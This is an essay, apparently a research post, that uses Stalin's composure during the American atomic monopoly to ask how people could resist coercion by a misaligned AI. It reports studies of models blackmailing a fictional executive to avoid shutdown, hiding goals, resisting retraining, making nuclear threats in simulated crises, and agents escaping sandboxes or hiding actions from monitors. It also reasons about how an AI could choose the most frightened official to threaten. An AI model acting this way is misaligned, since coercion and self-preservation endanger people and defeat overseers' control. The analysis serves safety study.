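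Berlin also shows that Stalin's outward indifference was far from reckless. He talked as if he did not fear the bomb, but his officers behaved as though they had orders not to start a war. If Stalin's calm had convinced the Americans that he would fight over Berlin, they might have thought the airlift too dangerous to try.

### Restraint in arms, stubbornness in talks

Holloway judges that the atomic monopoly affected Soviet policy in two ways. Fear of starting a war probably made Moscow more careful with its army, but the Soviet leaders also became "less cooperative and willing to compromise, for fear of seeming weak". Stalin could act on both fears by being difficult at conferences and careful with his army, because refusing to sign a treaty carried little risk of an atomic attack, while shooting down an American transport plane might have started a war.

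The evidence for Stalin's stubbornness is better than the evidence for his restraint, because he set out stubbornness as a rule in his cable of December 1945. Historians have to infer his restraint from his actions, and he had reasons for it besides the American bomb, including the ruined state of his country and the much greater wealth of the United States.

Some writers have argued that the American atomic monopoly encouraged Stalin to take risks. In *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, Avey replies that this confuses obstinacy with a willingness to escalate. That is a fair answer for most of the period, when Soviet diplomats refused to give way but Soviet troops stayed where they were. It is less convincing for June 1948, when Stalin took a risk over Berlin, though he kept it small. He may have done so partly because he feared seeming weak while the Americans built a German state.

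### What Stalin gained and what it cost

Judged by what Stalin wanted after the war, the results were mixed.

| What Stalin wanted | Outcome by the end of 1949 |
|---|---|
| Friendly governments in Romania and Bulgaria | He kept them after accepting small changes |
| A Soviet atomic bomb | Soviet scientists tested one in August 1949 |
| An occupation zone in Japan | Truman refused |
| A role in running Italy and its former colonies | The Americans refused, and Moscow signed a peace treaty with Italy in 1947 |
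| Oil in northern Iran | Iran agreed, then went back on the agreement |
| Control of the Turkish Straits | Turkey refused |
| A weak Germany, or one open to Soviet influence | The Western zones became a state tied to the West |

Stalin mostly kept what the Red Army already held and failed to gain more. Appearing calm about the bomb may have helped him hold out over Romania, but he also had troops in Bucharest when the Americans had none. The show was more useful for gaining time. He needed four years to build a bomb, and no American government forced him to make concessions in exchange for that time.

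The posture also worked against Stalin. According to the Carnegie Quarterly review, Holloway concludes that refusing to be intimidated seems to have brought "a quicker breakdown of cooperation than Stalin might have envisaged". He also thinks that Stalin's "war of nerves" after 1945 strengthened the Western belief that the Soviet Union was aggressive and that the West had to form NATO and arm itself. Americans and Europeans could not see the caution behind Soviet conduct. When Stalin said in a speech at the Bolshoi Theatre in February 1946 that wars were inevitable as long as imperialism existed, many of them took him to mean that he was willing to start one. Holloway thinks they were more alarmed than the speech warranted.

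The North Atlantic Treaty was signed in April 1949, during the Berlin blockade. Holloway argues that the bomb gave the Americans confidence and made them more willing to make such commitments. If so, they gained a political benefit from their atomic monopoly, which Stalin was trying to prevent. Although he had guarded against concessions by Molotov in negotiations, he could not stop the Americans from using the bomb to reassure the French and the Dutch.

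The show of indifference was not the only cause of all this. Soviet actions in Eastern Europe and Berlin frightened the West far more than Molotov's manners did. Large-scale rearmament came later still. NSC 68, an American government paper of April 1950, called for it in response to the Soviet atomic test, but rearmament on that scale seemed unrealistic until North Korea invaded the South that June. The American defence budget then tripled by 1953. Some in Washington also opposed cooperation. According to a summary by the Rising Powers Initiative, Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko argue in their book on the bomb and the origins of the Cold War that Truman was at first willing to consider cooperation, but found that it would be political suicide, especially once the public learned of Soviet atomic spies.

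### Other reasons for American restraint

Stalin's show of indifference could have prevented an American demand backed by the atomic bomb only if the Americans would otherwise have made one, and there are good reasons to doubt that.

Truman did not want to use the bomb again. He defended the attacks on Japan, but in the Korean War he did not seriously consider atomic bombing, even after China had entered and American troops were retreating. By then he had about three hundred bombs. His reluctance extended to enemies other than Stalin, although Stalin's first few bombs may have added to it. Truman's allies also held him back. After Truman gave reporters the impression in November 1950 that General Douglas MacArthur might decide whether to use the bomb, Clement Attlee flew to Washington to make sure that MacArthur would not make that decision.

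Soviet efforts may have contributed to this reluctance. In February 1953 John Foster Dulles, the new secretary of state, complained to the National Security Council of Soviet success in "setting atomic weapons apart from all other weapons". President Eisenhower agreed that the taboo would have to be destroyed. Dulles was presumably exaggerating Moscow's influence, since Hiroshima horrified people without any prompting from communist petitions. If he was even partly right, though, the Soviet campaign against atomic weapons helped create a taboo that Stalin's remarks about weak nerves could not have created.

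The small stockpile may explain some of Truman's restraint, but it was probably not the main reason. In 1946 he knew that he had only a handful of bombs and that dropping them would not win the war if Stalin defied him. If this shortage had been the main obstacle, he should have become bolder as it eased, but by 1949 the stockpile was many times larger and he was making no more demands than before.

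Western Europe's vulnerability to the Red Army gave the Americans a lasting reason not to start a war, and it probably mattered a great deal in 1948. It mattered less in September 1945, when large American and British armies had not yet gone home. Even then, Byrnes did not turn his vague hopes for the bomb into a demand.

The most convincing explanation is that the Americans had no demand worth an atomic war. They disliked the governments of Romania and Bulgaria, but the Soviet Union cared far more about both countries than they did. The Americans cared much more about Germany, but they could carry out their plans there without Soviet permission. They needed Stalin only for access to Berlin, and the airlift gave them that without his agreement.

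Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a failed atomic threat would have hurt the Americans 20 times as much as a friendlier Romanian government would have helped them. The threat would then have been worth making only if the chance of Stalin yielding was above 20/21, or about 95%. A very modest show of calm would have kept their estimate below that. But given what they knew of Stalin, they would probably have been less than 95% sure anyway, so the calm may have added nothing.

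Research on other crises also suggests that a nuclear power would have had trouble extracting concessions. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) studied more than 200 military threats made between 1918 and 2001 to compel another state to do something. According to *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, the Arms Control Association's review of their later book, states with nuclear weapons succeeded 20% of the time and states without them 32%. Even states with a nuclear monopoly over their target succeeded only 16% of the time, against 33% for states without nuclear weapons. *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser, 2024) replies that only six of the fifty threats made by nuclear-armed states included a threat to use nuclear weapons. It finds ten real nuclear threats since 1945 that were meant to compel, about 30% of which succeeded. It also argues that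 a government that expects a nuclear threat and stays in a dispute anyway is likely to be unusually determined, so such cases are weak evidence of how well a threat works on a government that doesn't expect it. Its list includes the American threat to Japan in August 1945 but none against the Soviet Union during the American nuclear monopoly, and it counts the Berlin blockade as deterrence.

### A threat that nobody made

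The lack of an atomic demand is what one would expect if Soviet calm discouraged the Americans, but also if Truman was never going to make one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of getting through the monopoly without a demand was 90% if the calm worked and 80% if it did nothing, because of everything else holding Truman back. Someone who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely should then put the chance that the calm worked at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%, so four years without a demand would barely change their estimate. If Truman had been eager to threaten, so that the second figure was only 30%, the same four years would raise the estimate to 75%.

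A successful show of firmness is hard to detect because it may prevent threats from being made. Downes and Glaser accept that governments may not bother to threaten a target they think is highly resolved, which would leave easier targets overrepresented among the threats historians can study. Stalin's show of indifference may have deterred American threats in this way, but those threats would also be missing from the record if American leaders had never wanted to make them.

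Concessions can be overlooked in a similar way if a frightened government gives something up before anyone asks. Downes and Glaser doubt that this happens much. They argue that a target has good reason to wait, since the threat may never come, and that concessions large enough to matter would be easy to see. That may be true of handing over territory, but it is less true of things Stalin chose not to do, such as sending troops back into Iran or shooting at the airlift, because nobody can list all the plans he dropped before they were written down.

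The Americans may also have asked for less than they wanted because they expected Stalin to refuse. A contributor to Duck of Minerva, a political science blog, gives the example of strong states that demand 90% of what is in dispute and weak states that demand 30%. If each gets its way half the time, the strong states still gain three times as much. If the Americans did lower their demands, the reduction would not show up as a failed threat or a refused demand.

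Byrnes's conduct in the autumn of 1945 is the best evidence that the show had some effect. He went to London in September hoping that the bomb would make Molotov more pliable. After that conference failed, he asked for another in Moscow, on terms that suited Stalin, and brought a proposal for a United Nations commission on atomic energy. Truman had agreed on the commission with the British and Canadian prime ministers in November, so it was not simply Byrnes's response to Molotov. But by December Byrnes had moved from relying on the bomb's silent influence to trying another approach.

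## Could people threatened by an AI hide their fear from it?

Stalin could act unafraid partly because Truman and Byrnes could not read his cables to Molotov. People may one day be threatened by an AI that can read their private messages. Suppose a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, gained control of weapons that could kill a great many people and demanded that governments give something up, such as their ability to switch it off. This would be compellence of the kind Stalin expected from Byrnes, and officials would have a similar reason to look calm.

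The scenario is hypothetical, as nobody has reported an AI making demands backed by weapons it controls. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). Some smaller parts of the scenario have occurred in tests, where language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) have blackmailed people and, in simulated crises, made nuclear threats.

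There is also one real, though very mild, case of an AI putting pressure on someone. In February 2026 an AI agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used charting library, and a maintainer named Scott Shambaugh rejected it. The agent responded with a blog post accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026). *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes the post as an attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision.

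### Blackmail in tests

In 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published tests of models from across the industry in fictional workplaces. In the best-known test, the model handled a company's email, where it could read that it was about to be shut down and that the man responsible was having an affair. Models often threatened to expose him. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* gives the highest rate as 96%, for Claude Opus 4.

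Such threats need not be explicit. *Thought Branches* (2025), a separate study of a shutdown scenario, sorts the models' responses into six strategies, including explicit blackmail and veiled threats. A response counts as explicit only if the model directly threatens to reveal private information unless it gets its way. With a veiled threat, the target has to infer this, much as Byrnes had hoped Molotov would.

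The man in Anthropic's test had no chance to hide his fear by looking calm, because the model could infer it from the facts. An AI with weapons would hardly need to see people's faces to know that they fear death. Similarly, the Americans never doubted that Stalin wanted to keep Moscow from being bombed. He hid whether he would make concessions to prevent it, and people would have to hide the same thing from an AI.

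In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the models resorted to blackmail. Claude's safety training at the time had consisted almost entirely of chat conversations. They think that when the model had to act on its own with tools, it treated the instructions as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved the way AIs do in such stories, a pattern it had probably learned from science fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

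If this explanation is right, looking calm might do nothing. Hiding fear works on a threatener that estimates whether its target will yield, and a model that makes a threat because one seems to fit the story may never make that estimate.

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to train the behaviour away. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across three tests, including the blackmail test. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which a user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice, worked at least as well. Anthropic says no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the original test.

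That is less reassuring than it sounds, because training on scenarios that resemble a test can improve the score without fixing the underlying problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such training and almost never resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved far more often than later models did. In the summer of 2026, Lynch and colleagues found newer models from several developers acting against their users' instructions in simulations. The researchers were looking for failures, so their results do not show how common such behaviour is in ordinary use.

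### An observer that could read the mail

Truman's government was badly placed to detect the fear Stalin was hiding. Soviet newspapers printed what Stalin wanted, and his officials were afraid to speak freely. Stalin also had better spies, so he knew more about American secrets than Truman's government knew about Soviet ones.

With an AI, the advantage could be reversed. Officials discuss their doubts in emails and messages, and increasingly use AI tools to draft their memos. An AI with access to these could read an official's private opinion of a threat within minutes of making the threat. It could also study opinion polls and news reports to see which country was closest to giving in. Open societies argue about the dangers of AI in public, so many politicians, company executives and scientists have already put their fears on record. They could not take this back after a threat, and sudden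 calm would look like an act.

All of this is conjecture, and private messages may reveal less than expected. Historians have many of Stalin's private remarks and still disagree about how much the bomb frightened him. Officials today also consider who will read their words when they write.

The public record can be wrong as well. After the matplotlib incident, the technology news site Ars Technica published an article that quoted Shambaugh as warning about AI agents that research people and publish stories about them. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh writes that he never said this. He suspects that the reporters asked a chatbot for quotations and that it made some up when it could not open his blog. Ars Technica admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations. An AI looking for worried people could have found that article and put Shambaugh on its list.

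Public fear is also a poor guide to whether a government will concede, because frightened voters might want their leaders either to give the AI whatever it asked for or to attack its data centres.

The AI's ability to choose whom to threaten may matter more than its ability to read minds. In the Soviet Union, Stalin made the important concessions himself. A modern threatener might find many people who could each give it what it wanted. Suppose there are 20 of them, in different companies and countries, and that each has a 10% chance of giving in, independently of the others. If the AI threatens only one, it will probably fail. If it threatens all 20, the chance that at least one gives in is

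1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

Now suppose that any concession needs the agreement of two particular officials. The chance that both give in is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. These figures exaggerate the difference, because the same threat would frighten everyone at once and one person's surrender might encourage others. But an AI that could identify the most frightened person would not need to threaten all 20. Either way, people might gain more by limiting who can concede than by teaching everyone to look calm.

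### How well do models understand emotions?

Language models know a lot about what people feel. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave six models five standard tests in December 2024 and January 2025. In a typical question, a man's unpleasant supervisor has left, and the model must choose whether he is likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. Other questions are about how to handle an upset colleague. The models answered 81% correctly on average, compared with 56% for the people who took the tests when psychologists developed them.

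Some of these tests are online, so the models may have seen some of the questions during training. But memory is unlikely to explain the whole result. ChatGPT-4 also wrote new questions for each test, and in studies with 467 people these were about as difficult as the originals.

The harder problem is that the characters in the tests are not hiding anything. The scenarios describe what happened to them, and sometimes their heartbeat and facial expression too. A frightened minister would try to hide this kind of information. Schlegel and colleagues show that a model could probably work out that the minister ought to be afraid, but nobody doubted that. They did not test whether it could tell a frightened minister who would resist from one who would give in.

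### How models judged resolve in simulated crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) came closer to testing this. Payne, of King's College London, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, all of which now have successors. On each turn, a model rated its opponent's credibility and resolve, predicted the opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. It had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored these from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only verbal descriptions.

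The models predicted each other fairly well. Claude's predictions were within 50 points of the opponent's actual move 66% of the time, GPT-5.2's 59% and Gemini's 51%. They mostly judged opponents by comparing their words with their actions. In one game, Claude wrote that GPT-5.2 had bluffed about nuclear weapons twice and called such opponents "systematic bluffers". A government that loudly declared itself unafraid and then made small concessions would probably not fool models like these for long.

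Some of these judgements were less perceptive than they look. GPT-5.2 described one opponent as erratic, with a dangerously high tolerance for risk, but Payne's briefing for the game had described that leader in nearly the same words.

The models' worst mistakes came from reading restraint as weakness. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually announced restraint and then showed it, and its opponents concluded that they could safely escalate. It lost all four of these games against other models. In games with a deadline, it became far more aggressive and won six out of eight. In one of these, which had a 12-turn limit, Claude was close to victory on turn 11. Claude wrote that GPT-5.2 had not followed through on a nuclear threat and that "their resolve may be cracking". GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won.

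Trying to impress an AI with composure could backfire. Stalin wanted the Americans to take his calm for strength, but an AI might take it for passivity and demand more. The AI might also be wrong to see passivity, as Claude was, and make a threat that its target would never accept.

Payne's models were very hard to intimidate. He could see the opponent's response to 268 nuclear moves, including threats, and the opponent reduced its level of escalation only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options for withdrawing or making concessions. The design of the games explains at least part of this. In one scenario, the models were told that allies would defect if they backed down, and the rules generally gave territory to whichever side escalated further. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few to be statistically confident about all the findings. The models were playing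 against each other, so the games do not show how a model would judge a human.

Jensen and colleagues tested more models than Payne and asked for single decisions instead of running games. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, varied the countries and the wording, and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 responses. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model. Payne reports nuclear use in 95% of his games, but a game gives a model many turns in which to escalate.

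The models were also inconsistent. Although only the order of the options changed, all five answers agreed on just 43% of the escalation questions. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three models chose nuclear options more often after the researchers added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and mentioning a nuclear strike. A show of calm that discouraged an AI of this kind once might fail the next time for no apparent reason.

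### Rules against making concessions

Officials who could not concede would have less need to hide their fear. If a law prevented them from giving an AI what it demanded, and the AI believed the law would hold, the AI could read every message they wrote, see that they were all terrified, and still expect to gain nothing by threatening them.

Governments have tried something similar with kidnappers. The United States has long said that it will not pay ransoms to terrorists, partly because paying would encourage more kidnappings. A commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calls the country an honourable exception to the European habit of paying in secret. It says that kidnappers seem less interested in Americans than in Europeans, but that the evidence is largely anecdotal.

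The numbers only weakly support the idea that refusing to pay ransom deters kidnappers. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* counts 225 American hostages since 2001, compared with 148 Italians, 143 French and 137 Britons, and finds no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens are taken. These counts do not account for how many people from each country were living or working in dangerous places. RAND's *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, which covers 45 years of kidnappings, reports little evidence that the policy deters them, although it mentions one study that concluded American ransom payments would have led to more kidnappings.

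The harm to the hostages is clearer. According to New America's *American Hostages More Likely to Remain in Captivity or Die*, jihadist groups freed eight in ten hostages from the European Union but only one in four Americans and one in three Britons. The policy may have protected people who were never kidnapped and so don't appear in these figures, as its defenders could argue. But if that benefit were large, Americans should have been noticeably less likely to be kidnapped than Italians.

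A rule against giving in to threats might work better against an AI than against kidnappers. New America thinks kidnappings depend mainly on instability in places such as Iraq, Syria and Yemen, so many kidnappers probably take whoever is within reach and look into ransom policies later, if at all. An AI could read governments' laws before choosing which one to threaten. RAND's *Why the U.S. Swaps Prisoners but Doesn't Pay Ransom* (2014) points out that terrorists benefit from a kidnapping even when nobody pays, because they get publicity and throw governments into crisis. An AI that wanted only what it had demanded would get nothing from a refusal, unless it hoped that punishing one government would frighten the others.

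Governments also break such rules. In 1985 President Ronald Reagan declared that America would never make concessions to terrorists, but his government secretly sold weapons to Iran in the hope of freeing hostages in Lebanon. An article in War on the Rocks describes American policy in the twentieth century as "riddled with concessions". It also gives an example from the 1790s of why governments want such rules. Congress sent $1 million to free American sailors from the pirates of Algiers. Pirates from Tripoli then demanded their own payment, and over the next twenty years the pirates seized another 700 Americans.

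### Refusing when millions could die

A government that refuses to pay a ransom usually risks a few lives. If it refused the demands of an AI that controlled weapons, it might risk millions, and the refusal would be much harder to justify as a way to protect other people later.

The trade-off can be written down. Let t be the chance that the AI makes a threat if there is no rule, and s the chance that it does so if there is one. Conceding does harm C, which includes anything the AI can do afterwards with what it gained. If officials refuse, there is a chance r that the AI attacks and does harm D. Without the rule, officials give in and the expected harm is tC. With the rule, they refuse and it is srD. The rule therefore does less harm when

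s < tC / (rD).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that t and r are both 50%, that an attack would kill 10 million people, and that conceding would be as bad as 1 million deaths. The rule is worth having only if it cuts the chance of a threat from 50% to below 10%. The kidnapping studies found little sign of any deterrent effect, let alone one this large. If conceding were as bad as 4 million deaths, the rule would only have to cut the chance to below 40%, so its value depends heavily on what the AI demands.

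Even a rule that passes this test may not be believable. In the first example, once the AI has made its threat, refusing would lead to 5 million expected deaths, and conceding would be as bad as 1 million. The officials would have an overwhelming reason to break the rule, and an AI that foresaw this would threaten them anyway. If conceding were worse than 5 million deaths, for instance because it would put the AI permanently in charge, they would have good reason to refuse even without the rule. So the rule makes a difference only when officials would be tempted to accept a demand, which is also when they are most likely to abandon the rule.

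Governments could try to enforce the rule by removing the power to concede, for example by requiring several countries to agree before anyone could hand over what the AI wanted. Payne cites experimental work suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them, and a refusal that nobody could reverse might be more credible for the same reason. It would also be more dangerous, because if the AI did not understand or believe in the arrangement, people could die over a demand that their government would gladly have met. Many of the dead might be from countries that had no say in the rule.

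For these reasons an absolute ban on concessions is hard to justify. A better, narrower rule could forbid any single official or company to concede alone, and ban only those concessions that would leave people unable to resist the next demand. Leaders could still buy time with smaller concessions, although these would show the AI that threats sometimes work.

### Could calm provoke a demonstration?

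In 1973 terrorists in Sudan took three hostages, two American officials and a Belgian. When reporters asked President Richard Nixon about the demands, he said of giving in to blackmail, "we cannot do so and we will not do so." The terrorists heard the news on the radio, according to RAND, and murdered all three men within hours. Nixon had publicly told the captors that they had nothing to gain by waiting, but they may have been planning to kill the hostages anyway, so his firmness may not have caused the deaths.

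A similar episode occurred in Payne's games. Gemini, playing one of the leaders, decided that Claude was using "nuclear theater" to make up for a weak military position. Gemini ordered a nuclear demonstration of its own to show that it was not intimidated. An AI that thought people were not taking it seriously might likewise choose to prove that its weapons worked, which could kill many people.

People could reduce this danger by admitting that the weapons were a threat, as Stalin did to Werth, while still refusing the demand. They could also keep talking, to give the AI some reason to wait. A flat refusal with a show of boredom would be the riskiest response.

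Time pressure makes the danger worse. Payne recorded the highest level of escalation each model reached in each game. GPT-5.2's median was 175 in games without a deadline, which meant moving nuclear weapons forward, and 900 in games with one, which is beyond threatening to destroy cities. Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios containing them, but the model seems to have taken much greater risks when it expected to lose by waiting.

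Stalin's calm depended on waiting for a bomb of his own, and Truman did not attack while he still had the advantage. People threatened by an AI would probably also stall while they looked for a way to disable it. If the AI found out, perhaps by reading their messages, it would, like Truman, have limited time to use its advantage.

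## What could people hold at risk that an AI would want to keep?

Stalin relied on his army's ability to hold Western Europe hostage as well as on appearing calm. Even an AI that could read everyone's messages might hold back if carrying out its threat meant losing something it wanted to keep.

### Five conditions

Western Europe made a good counter-hostage because the Americans valued it and Soviet troops could reach it, even after the first weeks of atomic bombing. Stalin could also leave it alone if the Americans did not attack him, and it was worth far more to them than anything they might have demanded. People threatened by an AI would need to find something that meets the same five conditions:

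1. The AI values it.
2. People can reach it.
3. They could still damage it after the AI's first blow.
4. They would spare it if the AI withdrew its threat.
5. Losing it would cost the AI more than its demand is worth.

An AI has less reason than the Americans had to expect that people would spare what it values. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that an AI with goals of its own should already expect to be shut down. An AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth much less to the owner than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%, so the owner will want to switch it off or retrain it, and the law allows this. Threatening to punish such an AI adds no deterrence, because it can't end up worse off than it already expects to.

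This fits into the earlier model of threats, in which K is what defiance costs the threatener. Let V be what the AI's continued operation is worth to it. Let u be the chance that it loses this if people defy its threat, and w the chance that it loses it even if it never threatens anyone. Then

K = (u − w)V.

If V is 100, u is 60% and w is 55%, K is only 5. If a successful threat would gain the AI 10, it should go ahead whenever it thinks the chance that people will yield is above one third. If people could convince it that w was only 10%, K would rise to 50, and the AI would have to be more than 83% sure that they would yield. In this example, a believable promise to leave a peaceful AI running helps slightly more than making shutdown certain after a threat, which would raise K only to 45.

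A counter-hostage is useful only against some AIs. Salib and Goldstein set aside systems weak enough for people to control reliably, as they think today's are, and systems strong enough to attack without risk. They focus on the wide range in between, where an AI might win a conflict but could also lose badly.

### Three candidates

The most obvious things to hold at risk are the AI's compute, the human work that keeps its machines running, and progress toward its goals.

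| Condition | Compute | Human labour and supply chains | Progress toward its goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI values it | Very likely | While it still needs people | By definition |
| People can reach it | In known data centres | Yes, by refusing to work | Only if they know the goals |
| They can act after a first blow | If the controls are out of its reach | If enough workers survive | Unclear |
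| They can spare it | Yes, by restoring power | Yes, by going back to work | Not after deleting or retraining the AI |
| Its loss outweighs the demand | If few copies run elsewhere | Perhaps, but slowly | Possibly |

Compute is the best candidate. Almost any goal is easier to pursue with more chips and electricity, so people can be fairly confident that an AI wants them without knowing its goals. Compute is also concentrated. A few factories, mostly in Taiwan, make the most advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes their most advanced lithography machines. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study for RAND, Vermeer (2025) treats all of a nation's data centres as a relatively small series of targets.

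But this is truer of the compute that developers need to train a leading model than of what they need to run one. A finished model can run on far less hardware, so an AI that lost the big data centres would have fewer resources and be slower but might still exist.

People could also cut off an AI's compute by degrees. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) points out that, unlike a person, an AI can go offline for a while without permanent harm. People could therefore carry out part of their threat and then undo it, which Stalin could not have done by occupying half of France for a week. For example, they could cut the power to one data centre and restore it when the AI backed down.

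### Do models try to stay switched on?

Salib and Goldstein say that existing AIs actively resist attempts to change their goals. In one experiment they cite, leading models used deception, manipulation and self-preservation when these served the objectives the researchers had given them. In another, as they describe it, models hid unwanted goals and behaved well only when they believed they were being tested. They also mention a version of Claude that Anthropic had deliberately made misaligned, which decided to hide its true goal until it had passed every evaluation. The blackmail tests also support this, since the model in the best-known one was about to be shut down.

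These experiments used constructed situations, and they do not show that a model would defend itself in ordinary use. They also do not establish what the models were protecting. A model that avoids shutdown in order to finish a task may have no reason to avoid it afterwards, or at all if it expects another copy to finish the job. Threatening to shut it down would then work only while a shutdown would prevent it from reaching its goal.

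A forum post, *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI*, describes an imaginary AI that would mind being shut down a great deal. The model can design a successor but, like the people who build AIs, hasn't solved the problem of making sure that what it builds shares its goals. It therefore has good reason to preserve itself, because it can't rely on anyone else to pursue those goals. The post treats kill switches as a source of leverage over such an AI. People would lose much of this leverage if the model learned to build a loyal successor.

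### Can developers halt their own systems?

OpenAI has halted work on its most advanced models more than once in 2026. On 18 August, the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited two reasons for concern, a July incident in which OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that a coming model might have critical hacking abilities. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety.

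In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI said it had contained the incident, and again stopped training its most capable models. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company resumed training and internal use of these models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

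During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and used such flaws to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It also said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding their activity.

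The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had also found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the organisations that it had since patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

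The pauses are good evidence that a developer can reach its own machines. They are weaker evidence about a hostile AI, because none of these accounts describes a model trying to prevent the pause. Switching off an AI also depends on noticing that something is wrong, which may be the harder step, given the flaws in monitoring. Eleven days is also a short time, and an AI might reasonably doubt that a company would leave its most valuable product idle for months, so threatening a long interruption would be less believable than threatening a brief one.

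Governments might be more willing to bear such losses than companies. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states deter one another from reckless AI projects by threatening to sabotage those projects. The threats are aimed at rival governments rather than AIs, but the proposal assumes that a state could and would disable compute it did not own.

### Could people simply stop working?

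Data centres need people to maintain them, supply spare parts and keep the electricity running. An AI that relied on these people would have a problem that Truman never had, because its own weapons would damage its counter-hostage. An American atomic bomb on Leningrad would not have stopped the factories in Detroit, but an AI that killed millions of people might kill those who repaired its chips, or cause a collapse that stopped new chips from arriving. The AI would suffer this loss even if every government was too frightened to retaliate.

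Labour is less useful as something for people to withhold deliberately. Chips keep working for years, so a refusal to make new ones would hurt the AI too slowly to answer an ultimatum that expires within days. A strike by technicians and power workers would work faster, but nearly all of them would have to take part, because the AI could bribe or frighten a few into staying and would need only enough of them to keep some of its machines running. It could also aim its weapons at places that contributed nothing to its supplies.

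How long an AI would need people is uncertain. Vermeer assumes that an AI able to threaten humanity as a whole could survive without human maintainers, so people could not rely on its need for them in the cases that worry him most. Salib and Goldstein expect human work to stay valuable for longer than many people think, because of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI could either repair a machine in one hour or earn $1,000 by spending that hour on something else. A person who took ten hours at $30 an hour would charge $300 for the repair, so the AI would come out $700 ahead by hiring the person, even though it is ten times faster.

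That is a good reason for the AI to trade, but it gives the person only a weak threat. If the person refused, the AI would lose $700 and do the repair itself. A threat to withhold human labour is strongest while the AI can't do the work at all.

### What if nobody knows what the AI wants?

In theory, threatening the AI's goals directly would work best, since it values these by definition, but people would have to know what the goals were. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack. A week into the simulated crisis, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure "without known motives". Officials in that position could not tell which of the agents' projects to threaten.

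This objection also applies to offering an AI something it wants. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* notes that a deal requires one party to want something and the other to know what it is. An AI might tell people its goals, but it could lie, just as a government can pretend not to care about something it would hate to lose.

Compute is the best thing for people to hold at risk, because an AI would need it for almost any goal. But an AI that had nearly achieved its goal, or cared only about the next few hours, would not be deterred by a threat to cut the power to its computers later.

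Another drawback of threatening an AI's goals, even when people know them, is that a partly misaligned AI shares some of those goals with people. If it wants to cure diseases and also to escape control, wrecking its medical research would hurt the patients that research could help.

### Offering something instead

Salib and Goldstein would rather give an AI a reason to keep the peace. They model humans and AIs as two players who can each attack or ignore the other. An attack is an attempt to disempower the other side permanently. Switching the AI off or retraining it counts as an attack by humans.

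| | AIs attack | AIs ignore humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans ignore AIs | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by ignoring humans. If humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring humans. The AIs do better by attacking in both cases, and so do humans, so each side ends up with 1,000 when it could have had 3,000.

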